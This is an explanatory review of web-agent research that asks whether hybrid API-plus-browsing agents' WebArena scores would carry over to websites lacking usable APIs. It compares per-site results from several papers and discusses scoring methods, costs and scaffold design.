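# Whether hybrid-agent benchmark scores transfer to websites without usable APIs

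## Web agents, APIs and the WebArena test sites

A web agent is a language model running in a program that lets it do tasks on websites, such as finding an old order in an online shop or opening an issue on a software project. This program, called the scaffold, turns each page into something the model can read, performs the action the model picks, and records what has happened so far.

Many web agents work through a site's graphical user interface (GUI), the pages, buttons and forms that human visitors use. Others write code that calls the site's application programming interface (API), which lets programs request data or actions without using those pages. A hybrid agent can do both. Hybrid agents have scored well on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on privately hosted copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a few other sites. Every one of those copies has an API of some kind.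 Many real websites have none that an agent could use, and it is unclear how well hybrid agents would perform on them.

### How an agent reads and operates a page

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a web agent's basic loop. At each step, the model receives the user's request, the current page and its earlier actions, and replies with one action. The browser performs the action and returns the resulting page. The loop ends when the model issues a "stop" action, with an answer if the task calls for one, or runs out of steps.

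The scaffold can present a page as raw HTML arranged in a tree of nested elements (the DOM tree), as a screenshot, or as an accessibility tree. The accessibility tree is a trimmed version of the DOM tree that keeps only the elements that matter for showing the page's content, and lists each element's role (such as link or button), text and a few properties. It is far more compact than the full HTML, and the baseline agents of Zhou and colleagues used it.

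Each element in the tree also has a number. If a button appears as "[1582] Add to Cart", the model writes "click [1582]" and the browser clicks it, so the model can choose from a numbered list without having to locate a point on the screen. The other actions are typing into a field, hovering, pressing keys, scrolling, switching tabs, going to an address and going back.

### How an API call works

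An API consists of endpoints, each of which is one address and operation, such as "list the commits of a project" (a commit is a saved set of changes to a project's files). A program sends a request to that address over HTTP, the protocol browsers use. A GET request reads something, and a POST request usually creates something. In GitLab's *REST API* manual, the request to list all projects on a GitLab site is a single line. Some endpoints also require an access token, a secret string in the request that proves the caller may act for an account. The site replies with a status code and any data, typically as JSON, a structured text format with named fields.

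*Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares browsing with API calls on one task, counting the commits that the user SaptakS made to a project called a11yproject. The browsing agent logs in, clicks on the project, opens "Repository" and then "Commits", and finds a long list of other people's commits. It keeps scrolling until it runs out of steps at step 15, then wrongly answers that SaptakS made zero commits. The API route takes three lines of Python, which request the project's commits, parse the JSON reply, and count the entries whose author is SaptakS.

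The example oversimplifies the API call. In GitLab's *Commits API* manual, the address is longer than the printed one and the field is "author_name", not "author". More importantly, GitLab returns 20 entries per page by default and 100 at most, so a single request would count only SaptakS's commits among the first 20. Working code needs to loop over the pages of results, and Song and colleagues warn their agent about this in its prompt. The example also makes browsing look harder than it had to be. GitLab added an author filter to this endpoint in March 2023 because, according to the developer's note, users could already search commits by author on the site's own pages. If WebArena's copy has that search box, a browsing agent could have used it to skip most of the scrolling.

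Lines of code and browser steps are also different units. Over the whole benchmark, the API-only agent averaged 7.8 steps per task, nearly as many as the browsing agent's 8.4, because it spent most of its steps fetching documentation, recovering from errors and checking its output. The work still scales differently, because code can go through a thousand commits in one loop, while a browsing agent needs another step for every screenful.

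### Browsing, API-only and hybrid agents

A browsing agent acts only through the GUI, an API-only agent acts only by calling endpoints from code, and a hybrid agent may choose either method at each step of a task.

Song and colleagues built one agent of each type, all running on GPT-4o. Their hybrid agent receives a description of the site's API endpoints and the list of browser actions. The paper describes the agent as free to choose between them, but the prompt requires it to generally try the API first and to open a page to verify the result after using the API.

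One of the researchers' cases shows why combining API calls with browsing can help. The agents had to delete all negative reviews of a product, "Sybil running short", in the back office of an online shop. The API-only agent failed because it had no endpoint for retrieving or deleting reviews. The browsing agent failed because searching for the product and opening the results one by one took too many steps. The hybrid agent got the product's web address through the API, then opened that page and deleted the reviews by clicking.

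The sections below use "hybrid" as Song and colleagues define it, as does the position paper *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*. *Web$hell* (2026) instead uses the word for agents that combine web search with a browser.

### What WebArena consists of

Zhou and colleagues, then at Carnegie Mellon University, went through about 200 examples from their own browser histories and picked the most prominent categories of website. For each category, they set up a site on open-source software and filled it with data from real counterparts. The shop has about 90,000 products, the GitLab copy has 300 repositories, and the forum has more than 127,000 posts. Anyone can run the sites on their own machine and reset them to the same starting state between runs.

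The researchers avoided live websites to keep the comparison between agents fair. Live sites change their content without notice and use CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep automated visitors out), so two agents that ran a month apart would not have faced the same test. The researchers also logged the simulated users in beforehand with a stored cookie. These choices are sensible for a benchmark, but they remove several obstacles that an agent meets elsewhere.

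Song and colleagues break the 812 tasks down by site:

| Test site | Software behind it | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | GitLab | 180 | Submit a merge request and assign a reviewer |
| Map | OpenStreetMap | 109 | List the international airports within 50 km of a university by car |
| Shopping | Adobe Magento, shop front | 187 | Change the delivery address of the latest order |
| Shopping Admin | Adobe Magento, back office | 182 | Count the reviews that mention "satisfied" |
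| Reddit-like forum | Postmill | 106 | Count a user's comments with more downvotes than upvotes |
| Multi-site | Two sites in one task | 48 | Save the addresses of five recent forum posts to a file on GitLab |

There is also an offline copy of English Wikipedia for looking things up, which has no row of its own in this breakdown.

WebArena's 812 tasks come from only 241 templates, with an average of 3.3 variants each. The sample of websites is smaller still, because the tasks cover five main sites that run on four pieces of software. Another thousand tasks on the same sites would make the score more precise but would not increase the number of websites tested.

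When WebArena launched, the best agent, which ran on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, while human testers completed 78.24%. The top score is now 71.6%, according to a WebArena leaderboard run by the vendor Steel.dev.

### How WebArena decides that a task has succeeded

There are three kinds of check, depending on the task.

When a task asks a question, the checker compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. Depending on the question, the answer must match the reference exactly, contain certain words, or mean the same thing as the reference according to a language model. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop does not list, and the correct response to these is "N/A".

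When a task requires changing a site, a small program inspects the site afterwards. In one task, the agent must write a forum post about whether the user needs a car in New York. The program finds the newest post and checks that it is in the "nyc" forum and contains the words "a car in NYC".

When the task is to find a page, the agent must finish at the right URL. For "Checkout merge requests assigned to me", that is the URL of the GitLab page listing the merge requests assigned to the user.

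The checks on answers and changed state work the same way whether the agent uses a browser or an API, but an agent that never opens a browser doesn't reach a page that can be checked. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with WebArena Verified, a revised release of the benchmark. One of its checks looks for a particular network request from a browser, which an agent using an API has no reason to send, so the researchers had to adapt the scoring before comparing API use with browser use.

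WebArena Verified is a revision of WebArena that addresses weaknesses in the original scoring. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), it has audited tasks and reference answers, and its checks are deterministic. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) had people review all 165 tasks of a smaller edition and found a consistent gap between measured and observed performance. Test set-ups also differ. *Surfer 2* (2025) used a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges for some answers and gave its agent short starting prompts for each category of site. A gap of two or three points between WebArena scores from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better than another. Comparisons within one paper, with the same model and the same checks, are safer.

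### What makes an API usable

An API is usable if it covers the task, is documented, and the agent has both the technical access and the permission to use it. A site can therefore have an API that isn't usable. There are four ways a site can lack a usable API.

A website may publish no API for the task an agent is given. Song and colleagues give shopping on Amazon as their example. On such a site, a hybrid agent is a browsing agent that can also run code but has no site API to call.

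A website may publish an API that omits the task, as happens even on WebArena's well-equipped sites. The shop's API cannot add an item to a wish list, and GitLab's cannot retrieve a user's feed token (a key for subscribing to updates). *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025) argues that this is normal, because web APIs offer a far narrower range of actions than the pages do. A hybrid agent can still make some use of such an API, as the product-review case shows.

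A website may have a suitable API that an agent can't use because of its price, approval process or terms of use. GitLab's Commits API is open to free accounts, but an older edition of GitLab's *API Docs* lists another API as available only to customers on the "Silver" plan and above. In such cases, access depends on the user's account or contract, so a more capable model would not change it.

A site may also have only internal endpoints, the undocumented ones that its own pages call. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) claims that every modern website has them. The paper presents a tool that depends on this claim, so "every" may be too strong, but the general point is plausible. Internal endpoints don't meet the definition of "usable" because they aren't documented for outsiders, who often also lack permission to call them. Where a test site lacked documentation, Song and colleagues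 extracted the calls from the site's source code and had GPT-4o write the documentation. That is easy with open-source software, but on a commercial site an outsider can inspect only what the browser downloads, not the code on the server.

### The question of transfer

Song and colleagues report that their hybrid agent completed 38.9% of WebArena's tasks, against 14.8% for the browsing agent. They conclude that APIs, when available, are an attractive alternative to browsing alone. They tested only on WebArena, and one reason they give is that other benchmarks lack support for API calls. That is a fair reason for an experiment on APIs, but it means they chose the benchmark partly because APIs were available.

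Transfer is the degree to which a score on one set of sites predicts success on another. The stronger claim of transfer for hybrid agents is that an agent that completes 38.9% of tasks on the test sites would complete roughly the same share on new sites with no usable API. The weaker claim is that the hybrid agent would still beat the browsing agent on those new sites, whatever share it completes. Either claim could be false even if the original scores on the five test sites are accurate.

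## What produced the hybrid agent's score on WebArena

In the final version of their paper, published in 2025, Song and colleagues report that the hybrid agent completes 38.9% of WebArena's tasks, up from 35.8% in an earlier version. The API-only agent completes 29.2% and the browsing agent 14.8%.

The hybrid agent therefore leads the browsing agent by 24 points, but this lead overstates the value of having APIs. Several other browsing agents from the same period scored between 31% and 43% on the same benchmark without calling any API, so a large part of the lead probably comes from Song and colleagues' choice of a weak browsing agent for comparison.

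### How the three agents differ

All three agents ran on GPT-4o inside OpenHands, an open-source platform for building and testing agents. The browsing agent, which came with the platform, reads each page's accessibility tree and acts in a Chromium browser.

The API-only agent uses a design called CodeAct, in which the model acts by writing code, running it and reading the output. It has a command line and a Python notebook. Song and colleagues added instructions and examples for calling APIs. For sites with fewer than about 100 endpoints, they put the full API documentation in the prompt. For sites with more endpoints, the prompt held only a list of endpoints with short descriptions, and the agent could call a function to fetch the details of specific ones.

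The hybrid agent is the API-only agent with a browser added. Its prompt includes an access token for the API and the address of a page where the user is already logged in.

The comparison between the hybrid and API-only agents is fairly easy to interpret because the main difference is the browser, which adds 9.7 points. The comparison with the browsing agent is harder to interpret because the hybrid agent has API access, a Python notebook and a different scaffold. Python can be useful without an API. For example, a model could copy a column of order totals from a page and add them up in Python. A hybrid agent could still do this on a site without an API, so any points that came from it should transfer.

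### Scores on each site

The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed.

| Test site | Tasks | Browsing | API-only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 180 | 12.8 | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Map | 109 | 20.2 | 45.4 | 45.9 |
| Shopping | 187 | 10.2 | 25.1 | 25.7 |
| Shopping Admin | 182 | 22.0 | 20.3 | 41.2 |
| Reddit-like forum | 106 | 10.4 | 18.9 | 51.9 |
| Multi-site | 48 | 10.4 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
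| All | 812 | 14.8 | 29.2 | 38.9 |

These percentages mean that the browsing agent completed 120 tasks, the API-only agent about 237 and the hybrid agent 316.

Giving the API-only agent a browser made almost no difference on GitLab, the map and the shop front, where the hybrid agent completed only about two more of the 476 tasks. Of the roughly 79 tasks that the hybrid agent gained overall, 38 were in the shop's back office and 35 were on the forum.

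In the back office, the browsing agent completed 40 tasks, the API-only agent 37 and the hybrid agent 75, nearly the sum of the other two. This is roughly what one would expect if APIs and browsing suit different tasks and the hybrid agent usually finds the method that works.

On the forum tasks, the browsing agent completed 11 and the API-only agent 20, so together they completed at most 31. The hybrid agent completed 55, including at least 24 that neither of the others did. Some of these may need both methods, like the product-review task in the previous section. WebArena's scoring may explain others, because certain tasks require the agent to finish on a particular page, and the hybrid agent was prompted to open a page to verify its work. The hybrid agent may also simply be better at using a browser than the browsing agent. Song and colleagues don't separate these explanations, but the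 scores of other browsing agents on the forum, given below, favor the last one.

Song and colleagues argue that the quality of an API matters, and the API-only agent's scores fit that. They rated the APIs of GitLab and the map as good, the shop's as fair and the forum's as poor, and the API-only agent did best on the first two and worst on the forum. The number of endpoints seems to matter less, since the map has only 53 and the shop has 556. The hybrid agent's scores don't follow the ratings, since it did best on the forum, whose API they rated lowest.

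The paper also suggests that sites with good APIs tend to have cleaner pages, which would help browsing agents too. If so, the scores would transfer less well, because sites without APIs would also be harder to browse. But the evidence is weak. The browsing agent scored 10.2% on the shop front and 22.0% in the back office, although the two share an API, and it scored only 12.8% on GitLab despite its good API.

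The browsing agent also cost far less, at about $0.10 per task, compared with $1.20 for the API-only agent and $1.40 for the hybrid agent, even though the browsing and hybrid agents took almost the same number of steps (8.4 and 8.5). Most of the extra money went to long prompts full of API documentation. The hybrid agent cost $2.00 per task on GitLab, which has 988 endpoints, and $0.60 on the forum, which has 31. Song and colleagues think the better results justify the increase. That may be right for a user who needs the task done, but the browsing agent spent only about a fourteenth as much as the hybrid agent, and nobody tried spending the difference on better browsing.

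### How often the hybrid agent used each method

Song and colleagues also counted which methods the hybrid agent used on each task.

| Methods used | Tasks | Share of tasks | Completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API calls and browsing | 650 | 80.0% | 268 | 41.2% |
| Browsing alone | 98 | 12.1% | 23 | 23.5% |
| API calls alone | 64 | 7.9% | 25 | 39.1% |

These counts come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives slightly different shares and success rates, which seem to be left over from the earlier version because they work out to an overall score of 35.8%.

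The 80.0% in the first row is largely due to the prompt, because an agent that followed it would use both methods on nearly every task. It is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4o identified combining them as the best approach on its own.

The row for tasks that used both API calls and browsing doesn't show which method completed each task. If an API call returned an error and the agent then completed the task by clicking, the task still counts as using both. All 106 forum tasks are in this row, although the API-only agent could complete only 20 of them.

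The second row is the most likely to mislead. It shows that the hybrid agent completed 23.5% of the tasks on which it only browsed, but there are several reasons not to treat this as an estimate of how it would do on sites without APIs.

Most importantly, the agent itself chose which 98 tasks to do by browsing. It was prompted to browse when no useful API was available, so some of these tasks may have been ones the API didn't cover, which could make them harder than average. Others may have been easier than average because the answer was easy to find on the page. We can't tell from the success rate alone which kind was more common.

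The 98 tasks are also an unbalanced sample of the benchmark. The shop front contributed 72, GitLab 14, the map, the back office and the multi-site tasks four each, and the forum none. The agent completed one of the GitLab tasks. Even if the agent had picked the 98 tasks at random, the margin of error would be about eight points either way.

Finally, the agent still had the API documentation in its prompt while it browsed. On a site without an API, the prompt would be much shorter, which might improve the agent's browsing. But the agent would also lack any useful information the documentation might have contained about how the site was organized. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

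Comparing the agents only on the shop front removes the differences between sites, but the hybrid agent still chose which tasks to do by browsing alone. It completed 17 of those 72 tasks (24%), while the browsing agent completed 19 of all 187 shop-front tasks (10%). So either the hybrid agent was good at picking tasks that suited browsing, or it was better at browsing.

The obvious way to find out is to rerun the hybrid agent without the API documentation and access token, which is how a user would have to run it on a site with no usable API. Song and colleagues report results for three agents, but not for this one, so their paper doesn't directly measure how the hybrid agent performs without APIs.

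### Other browsing agents from the same period

The browsing agent's 14.8% was low for late 2024, barely above the 14.41% that Zhou and colleagues reported with GPT-4 in 2023.

The clearest comparison comes from *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024), which introduces a common set of tools for running web agents on different benchmarks. Its general-purpose browsing agent completed 31.4% of WebArena's tasks with GPT-4o, with a standard error of 1.6 points. That is more than twice the score of Song and colleagues' browsing agent, which also used GPT-4o and BrowserGym's browser actions. The BrowserGym agent could take up to 30 steps per task, kept a record of all its earlier reasoning, and had up to four attempts to produce a reply that the program could read.

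"GPT-4o" covers several versions of the model. The 31.4% is for the August 2024 version, and a very similar agent had scored 23.5% with an older one. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* suggests that the score may have improved because the newer version reasons better or because its training data included parts of the benchmark. The hybrid agent's lead shrinks from 24 points to 7.5 if the newer version is the right comparison, or to 15.4 if the older one is.

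Song and colleagues list two browsing agents that scored higher than their own browsing agent. AWM, from *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024), summarizes its past experience as reusable workflows. It scored 35.5%, 12 points above the BrowserGym baseline it started from. SteP, by Paloma Sodhi and colleagues, uses 14 strategies that its developers wrote by hand for WebArena, and it scored 36.5%.

In *AgentOccam*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a browsing agent that scored even higher, at 43.1%. They also reran SteP under the same conditions as their own agent. The table compares these scores with the hybrid agent's.

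| Test site | Hybrid | AWM | SteP, as listed by Song and colleagues | SteP, run again by Yang and colleagues | AgentOccam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 44.4 | 35.0 | 32.2 | 26.7 | 37.8 |
| Map | 45.9 | 42.2 | 31.2 | 35.8 | 46.8 |
| Shopping | 25.7 | 32.1 | 50.8 | 33.2 | 40.6 |
| Shopping Admin | 41.2 | 29.1 | 23.6 | 32.4 | 45.6 |
| Reddit-like forum | 51.9 | 54.7 | 57.5 | 52.8 | 61.3 |
| Multi-site | 16.7 | 18.8 | 10.4 | 12.5 | 14.6 |
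| All | 38.9 | 35.5 | 36.5 | 33.3 | 43.1 |

The hybrid agent beats AWM by 3.4 points and SteP by 2.4. Song and colleagues say that WebArena's tasks inspired SteP's prompts, and they claim the highest score only among agents without such task-specific help. The distinction is fair, and SteP's score would probably fall on unfamiliar sites. But the researchers also helped the hybrid agent by gathering API documentation for each site, and someone would have to supply that documentation for a new site.

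The shop front is the hybrid agent's worst site, and SteP completed about twice as many tasks there (95 against 48). The exact size of that gap isn't reliable, because single-site scores can vary widely between set-ups. When Yang and colleagues ran SteP again, its score on the shop front fell from 50.8% to 33.2%. Even at the lower score, SteP completed 14 more tasks than the hybrid agent. The shop's 556 endpoints didn't give the hybrid agent an advantage over an agent that only browsed.

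On the forum, AWM completed about three more tasks than the hybrid agent and SteP about six more, so the three performed about equally well. But the hybrid agent's largest lead over Song and colleagues' own browsing agent, 41.5 points, was also on the forum. If competent browsing agents can match the hybrid agent there, most of that lead is due to how badly their own agent did.

GitLab is the only site where the hybrid agent beats every browsing agent in the table. It also has the most extensive API, so any API advantage should appear there. The lead of 12 tasks out of 180 over AgentOccam is suggestive, but a difference of this size could easily arise by chance, and the two agents ran on different models.

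### How AgentOccam improved without APIs

AgentOccam is a useful comparison because Yang and colleagues tested it against a plain browsing agent that used the same model, GPT-4-Turbo. The plain agent scored 16.5% and AgentOccam 43.1%. This 26.6-point improvement came entirely from changing the model's input and available actions. It is slightly larger than the hybrid agent's 24-point lead.

The researchers first removed actions that the model tended to misuse, such as hovering, pressing key combinations and switching tabs. They added actions for taking notes and returning to the home page. They then removed scrolling and gave the model the whole page at once, because the agent often scrolled up and down aimlessly when it couldn't find what it needed. The browsing agent in the commit-counting example got stuck in a similar way.

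Showing whole pages made the prompts longer, so the researchers shortened the page text by merging duplicate labels and turning tables and lists into a simpler format. They also had the model mark the important parts of each page, and kept only those parts and their surroundings in its memory of earlier pages. They let the model divide a task into smaller plans and abandon a plan that wasn't working. None of these changes depends on the site having an API, and the researchers didn't write instructions for particular WebArena tasks.

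*WebChoreArena* (2025) later named AgentOccam and the BrowserGym agent among the best open-source agents on WebArena, so neither is an obscure comparison.

AgentOccam's 43.1% isn't strictly comparable with the hybrid agent's 38.9%. Yang and colleagues corrected some errors in WebArena's checks, although they say their agent also beats the baselines with the original checks. They also restarted runs that failed because of problems with the test sites, such as expired logins or the forum's posting limits. Both choices could have raised their scores. The 26.6-point improvement over their plain browsing agent is more reliable, because both agents ran in the same environment.

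API access might have improved even an agent that browses as well as AgentOccam, particularly on GitLab. But the gains from better browsing and from API access can't simply be added together. When Yang and colleagues gave AgentOccam the hand-written strategies from SteP, its score on the shop front rose from 40.6% to 46.5%, but its score in the back office fell from 45.6% to 36.3%, and its overall score dropped by two points. Extra help can distract a model that was already doing well without it, and a list of several hundred API endpoints might do the same.

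Yang and colleagues raised the overall score to 45.7% by using more computation at each browsing step. The model suggested several possible actions, and a second copy of GPT-4-Turbo chose between them.

### The score without the forum

The forum's software came with only 18 endpoints, and Song and colleagues wrote more to bring the total to 31. An agent can't count on anyone doing this for a real site, so the forum's contribution to the hybrid agent's lead is worth checking separately.

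The hybrid agent completed 316 of the 812 tasks, including 55 on the forum. Without the forum, it completed 261 of 706, or 37.0%. The browsing agent completed 120 of 812, including 11 on the forum. Without the forum, it completed 109 of 706, or 15.4%. Excluding the forum reduces the hybrid agent's lead from 24.1 percentage points to 21.5.

The agents could still have used the extra endpoints on two-site tasks that involve the forum, because they received the APIs of both sites on those tasks. With all 48 multi-site tasks also left out, the hybrid agent completed 253 of the remaining 658 tasks (38.4%) and the browsing agent completed 104 (15.8%), a lead of 22.6 points for the hybrid agent.

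The extra endpoints therefore explain very little of the hybrid agent's overall lead. Excluding the forum tasks even slightly improves its standing against the better browsing agents, which did well on them. Its lead over SteP, using the scores that Song and colleagues list, grows from 2.4 points to 3.7. AgentOccam completed 285 of the 706 remaining tasks (40.4%), so its lead over the hybrid agent narrows from 4.2 points to 3.4.

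### Limitations that Song and colleagues acknowledge

Song and colleagues acknowledge that WebArena may have too few tasks and too little variety, and that APIs differ greatly in how much they cover. They note that even GitLab's API doesn't cover some tasks, such as finding a user's official username from the name displayed on the site.

Song and colleagues' third limitation matters most for transfer. A browsing agent can start work on a new website without preparation, but an API-based agent needs someone to find the site's API documentation and add it to the agent's actions. They say this manual work makes their approach harder to extend to a wide range of sites, and they hope future tools will collect or generate the documentation automatically. In their experiment, people had prepared the documentation for every site before the hybrid agent attempted any tasks.

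## Whether the API advantage persists with stronger models and better browsing

Song and colleagues did not report how the hybrid agent performs without its APIs. In *The Tool Illusion*, Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran that agent on WebArena with and without APIs, using five newer models. With GPT-5, it completed 49.9% of the tasks with APIs and 36.5% without them.

So APIs still help a stronger model. But a different agent that only browses scored 52.9% with GPT-5, which means better browsing can make up for a missing API, at least on these test sites.

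### The hybrid agent with and without APIs

Lou and colleagues used the code and API documentation released by Song and colleagues, which covers an average of 437 endpoints per site. They tested the agent on the 764 single-site tasks. The percentages below are averages across the five sites, weighted equally.

| Model | Without APIs | With APIs | Gain in points | Share of score kept without APIs |
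|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.5 | 49.9 | 13.4 | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 26.2 | 42.7 | 16.5 | 61% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.3 | 38.9 | 19.6 | 50% |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | 16.6 | 31.2 | 14.6 | 53% |
| GPT-5-nano | 10.1 | 22.5 | 12.4 | 45% |

For GPT-5, the scores on the individual sites work out to about 276 completed tasks without APIs and 372 with them.

This is the best available estimate of what a hybrid agent loses when a site has no usable API, because Lou and colleagues ran each model in the same scaffold on the same tasks and changed only the API access.

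Models that browsed better generally lost a smaller share of their score without APIs, but the percentage-point gains from APIs did not follow the same order. GPT-5-nano gained the least, probably because it was too weak to use the APIs well. GPT-5 gained the second least, probably because it could already do more of the tasks by browsing.

The forum had the largest gain, or tied for it, with every model, at 19 to 27 points. This is odd because Song and colleagues rated its API lowest, though the endpoints they added may partly explain the gains. GPT-5 still gained an average of 12 points on the other four sites, so the forum doesn't account for most of the overall result.

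Both versions of the agent in this comparison ran on WebArena's own sites, where it was already logged in and nothing tried to block it. Pages on a real site without an API may also be harder to use. Lou and colleagues don't say whether the agent kept its Python notebook when they removed the APIs. If it didn't, some of the 13.4 points came from running code rather than from the APIs.

The hybrid agent is also poor at reading pages. Its scaffold joins the page's DOM and accessibility tree into one long, repetitive text and cuts off whatever doesn't fit. This probably makes APIs look more valuable than they would be to an agent that could read pages better.

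The agent also used more tokens (the units of text that models read and write, and providers charge for) and took more steps per task with APIs than without them. Lou and colleagues attribute this to the size of the API library, since the agent had to search for suitable endpoints and read about them before making calls.

### Tasks that depend on images

Lou and colleagues also tested the hybrid agent on the shopping and forum tasks in VisualWebArena, a related benchmark with tasks that require understanding images. GPT-5 completed 32.0% of these tasks without APIs and 35.4% with them, a gain of 3.4 points. The other four models gained between 4.0 and 8.2 points.

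On the shop, GPT-5 gained 8.1 points with API access in WebArena but only 3.7 in VisualWebArena. On the forum, it gained 18.8 and 3.1. The two benchmarks use similar sites, so the difference probably lies mostly in the tasks. A shop's API can return a product's name, price and photo address, but usually not a description of what the photo shows.

Lou and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They also had to adapt a text-only agent to the benchmark by adding the task images to its prompt and sometimes shortening the page text, which may have affected the scores. Still, the results suggest that the API advantage isn't a fixed property of a website, because an API with many endpoints can be nearly useless for a particular user's tasks.

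### A better browsing agent without APIs

Lou and colleagues ran two other systems, WALT and SkillWeaver, with and without learned tools. These tools are the systems' main feature, and are reusable functions that a model writes after exploring a site's pages. Without them, both systems are ordinary browsing agents.

With GPT-5 and no tools, SkillWeaver scored 39.2% and WALT scored 52.9%. The table compares WALT's scores with the hybrid agent's, all using GPT-5.

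| Test site | Hybrid without APIs | Hybrid with APIs | WALT without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 41.7 | 55.0 | 59.2 |
| Map | 37.6 | 53.2 | 62.4 |
| Shopping | 25.1 | 33.2 | 43.2 |
| Shopping Admin | 39.6 | 50.5 | 52.2 |
| Reddit-like forum | 38.7 | 57.5 | 47.4 |
| Average | 36.5 | 49.9 | 52.9 |

WALT did better than the hybrid agent on four of the five sites, including GitLab, despite GitLab's extensive API. The hybrid agent led by 10 points on the forum, but AgentOccam had scored even higher there by browsing, so a high score on that site doesn't require an API.

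WALT without tools beat the hybrid agent with APIs on all five models, not just GPT-5, by 1.8 to 7.3 points. SkillWeaver without tools scored lower than the hybrid agent on all five, so a browsing agent has to be good to match it.

The exact size of WALT's lead is less certain. In a breakdown of tool use, the counts add up to 788 tasks for WALT and 764 for the hybrid agent, so the two may not have attempted the same set. Lou and colleagues also fixed several problems in WALT's code, including one that affected logging in. It is safer to conclude that WALT did about as well by browsing as the hybrid agent did with APIs than that browsing is better.

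WALT would presumably also benefit from calling APIs. Nobody in this study gave it the endpoints, so we don't know whether a good browsing agent would gain 13 points from them or only two or three.

### Separating the model, scaffold, screenshots and APIs

WALT and SkillWeaver receive a screenshot of each page as well as its text, while the hybrid agent normally receives only text. To measure how much this matters, Lou and colleagues tested WALT and SkillWeaver without screenshots and the hybrid agent with them, using GPT-5 on two sites.

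| Agent | Back office, text only | Back office, with screenshots | Forum, text only | Forum, with screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid without APIs | 39.6 | 46.7 | 38.7 | 42.5 |
| Hybrid with APIs | 50.5 | 52.7 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
| WALT without tools | 46.2 | 52.2 | 37.7 | 47.4 |
| SkillWeaver without tools | 37.4 | 43.4 | 26.4 | 31.1 |

Screenshots helped every agent, but they helped the hybrid agent more when it had no APIs, so the gain from APIs shrank. In the back office, it fell from 10.9 points to 6.0 (from about 20 tasks to 11), and on the forum it fell from 18.8 points to 16.0 (from about 20 tasks to 17). With so few tasks, some of the change could be chance, but the gain fell on both sites.

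Screenshots also explain some of WALT's success. In their usual set-ups, WALT leads the hybrid agent without APIs by 12.6 points in the back office and 8.7 on the forum. Giving the hybrid agent screenshots closes about half of each gap. The rest must come from other parts of the scaffold, such as WALT's shorter page text and separate planner.

The choice of model has the largest effect. Replacing GPT-5-nano with GPT-5 adds 26 points to the hybrid agent without APIs and 28 points to WALT without tools. With GPT-5 and no tools or APIs, the best scaffold beats the worst by 16 points. Turning on the hybrid agent's APIs adds 13 points, and adding screenshots to an agent without tools or APIs adds between 4 and 10 on the two sites tested. These effects overlap, as the screenshot results show, so adding them up would greatly overestimate the performance of an agent that combined them all.

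On a site with no usable API, a developer can still use a stronger model, a better scaffold, and screenshots without the site owner's help.

### The same shops through four interfaces

WebArena's APIs came with the software, and nobody designed them for agents. Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, tested interfaces made for the purpose. They ran four simulated online shops with 4,421 product offers taken from real shops' pages, and gave agents 91 tasks, such as finding every offer for a particular processor or buying a product. The agents reached the shops in four ways:

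- The HTML agent browsed the shops' pages, reading the accessibility tree and keeping notes in a short-term memory.
- The MCP agent called functions for searching, filling a cart and checking out. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way for agents to find and call such functions, but each shop had its own function names and reply formats.
- The NLWeb agent sent each shop a question in plain language and received results in a format that all four shops shared. It used MCP functions to buy things.
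- The RAG agent (for "retrieval-augmented generation") searched an index of text crawled from all the shops' pages and never opened the pages themselves. It also had functions for buying things.

The HTML agent is a browsing agent and the MCP agent is close to an API-only agent. None of the four is a hybrid agent.

Averaged over four models, the HTML agent completed 57% of the tasks, the MCP agent 62%, the NLWeb agent 64% and the RAG agent 68%. A search task counted as complete only if the agent returned exactly the right set of products.

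Results differ widely between models, which the averages do not show. Steiner and colleagues report completion rates for four task categories. Weighting these rates by the number of tasks they list in each category, which covers 83 of the 91 tasks, gives an approximate total for each model.

| Model | HTML | MCP | NLWeb | RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 55% | 49% | 48% | 62% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50% | 62% | 63% | 65% |
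| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59% | 62% | 66% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 73% | 73% | 79% |

With GPT-5, the browsing agent was only about three points behind the MCP and NLWeb agents. With GPT-4.1, it was ahead of both, partly because it completed every purchase task and partly because the MCP agent completed only 11% of searches with vague requirements.

GPT-5's results also depended on the kind of task. The MCP agent did better than the HTML agent at making purchases (93% against 67%) and finding specific products (87% against 74%). The HTML agent did better at vague searches (60% against 47%) and at finding the cheapest suitable product (75% against 69%). An agent that could switch between the two might have beaten both, but Steiner and colleagues didn't test one.

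The comparison is somewhat unfair to browsing because the MCP, NLWeb and RAG agents all used a search engine that matches products by meaning, while the HTML agent had to use the shops' own search boxes. Some of the difference may therefore come from better search, which a site could also offer to human visitors. The RAG agent's success supports this explanation, because it got its product information from ordinary pages rather than the shops' APIs.

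Steiner and colleagues turned screenshots off for the HTML agent because screenshots had lowered its performance in earlier tests on the same shops. Lou and colleagues found the opposite on WebArena, so screenshots don't help every browsing agent.

The clearest advantage of the other interfaces was efficiency.

| Interface | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 241,136 | $0.52 | 291 s |
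| MCP | 139,569 | $0.27 | 62 s |
| NLWeb | 71,214 | $0.10 | 53 s |
| RAG | 46,667 | $0.10 | 50 s |

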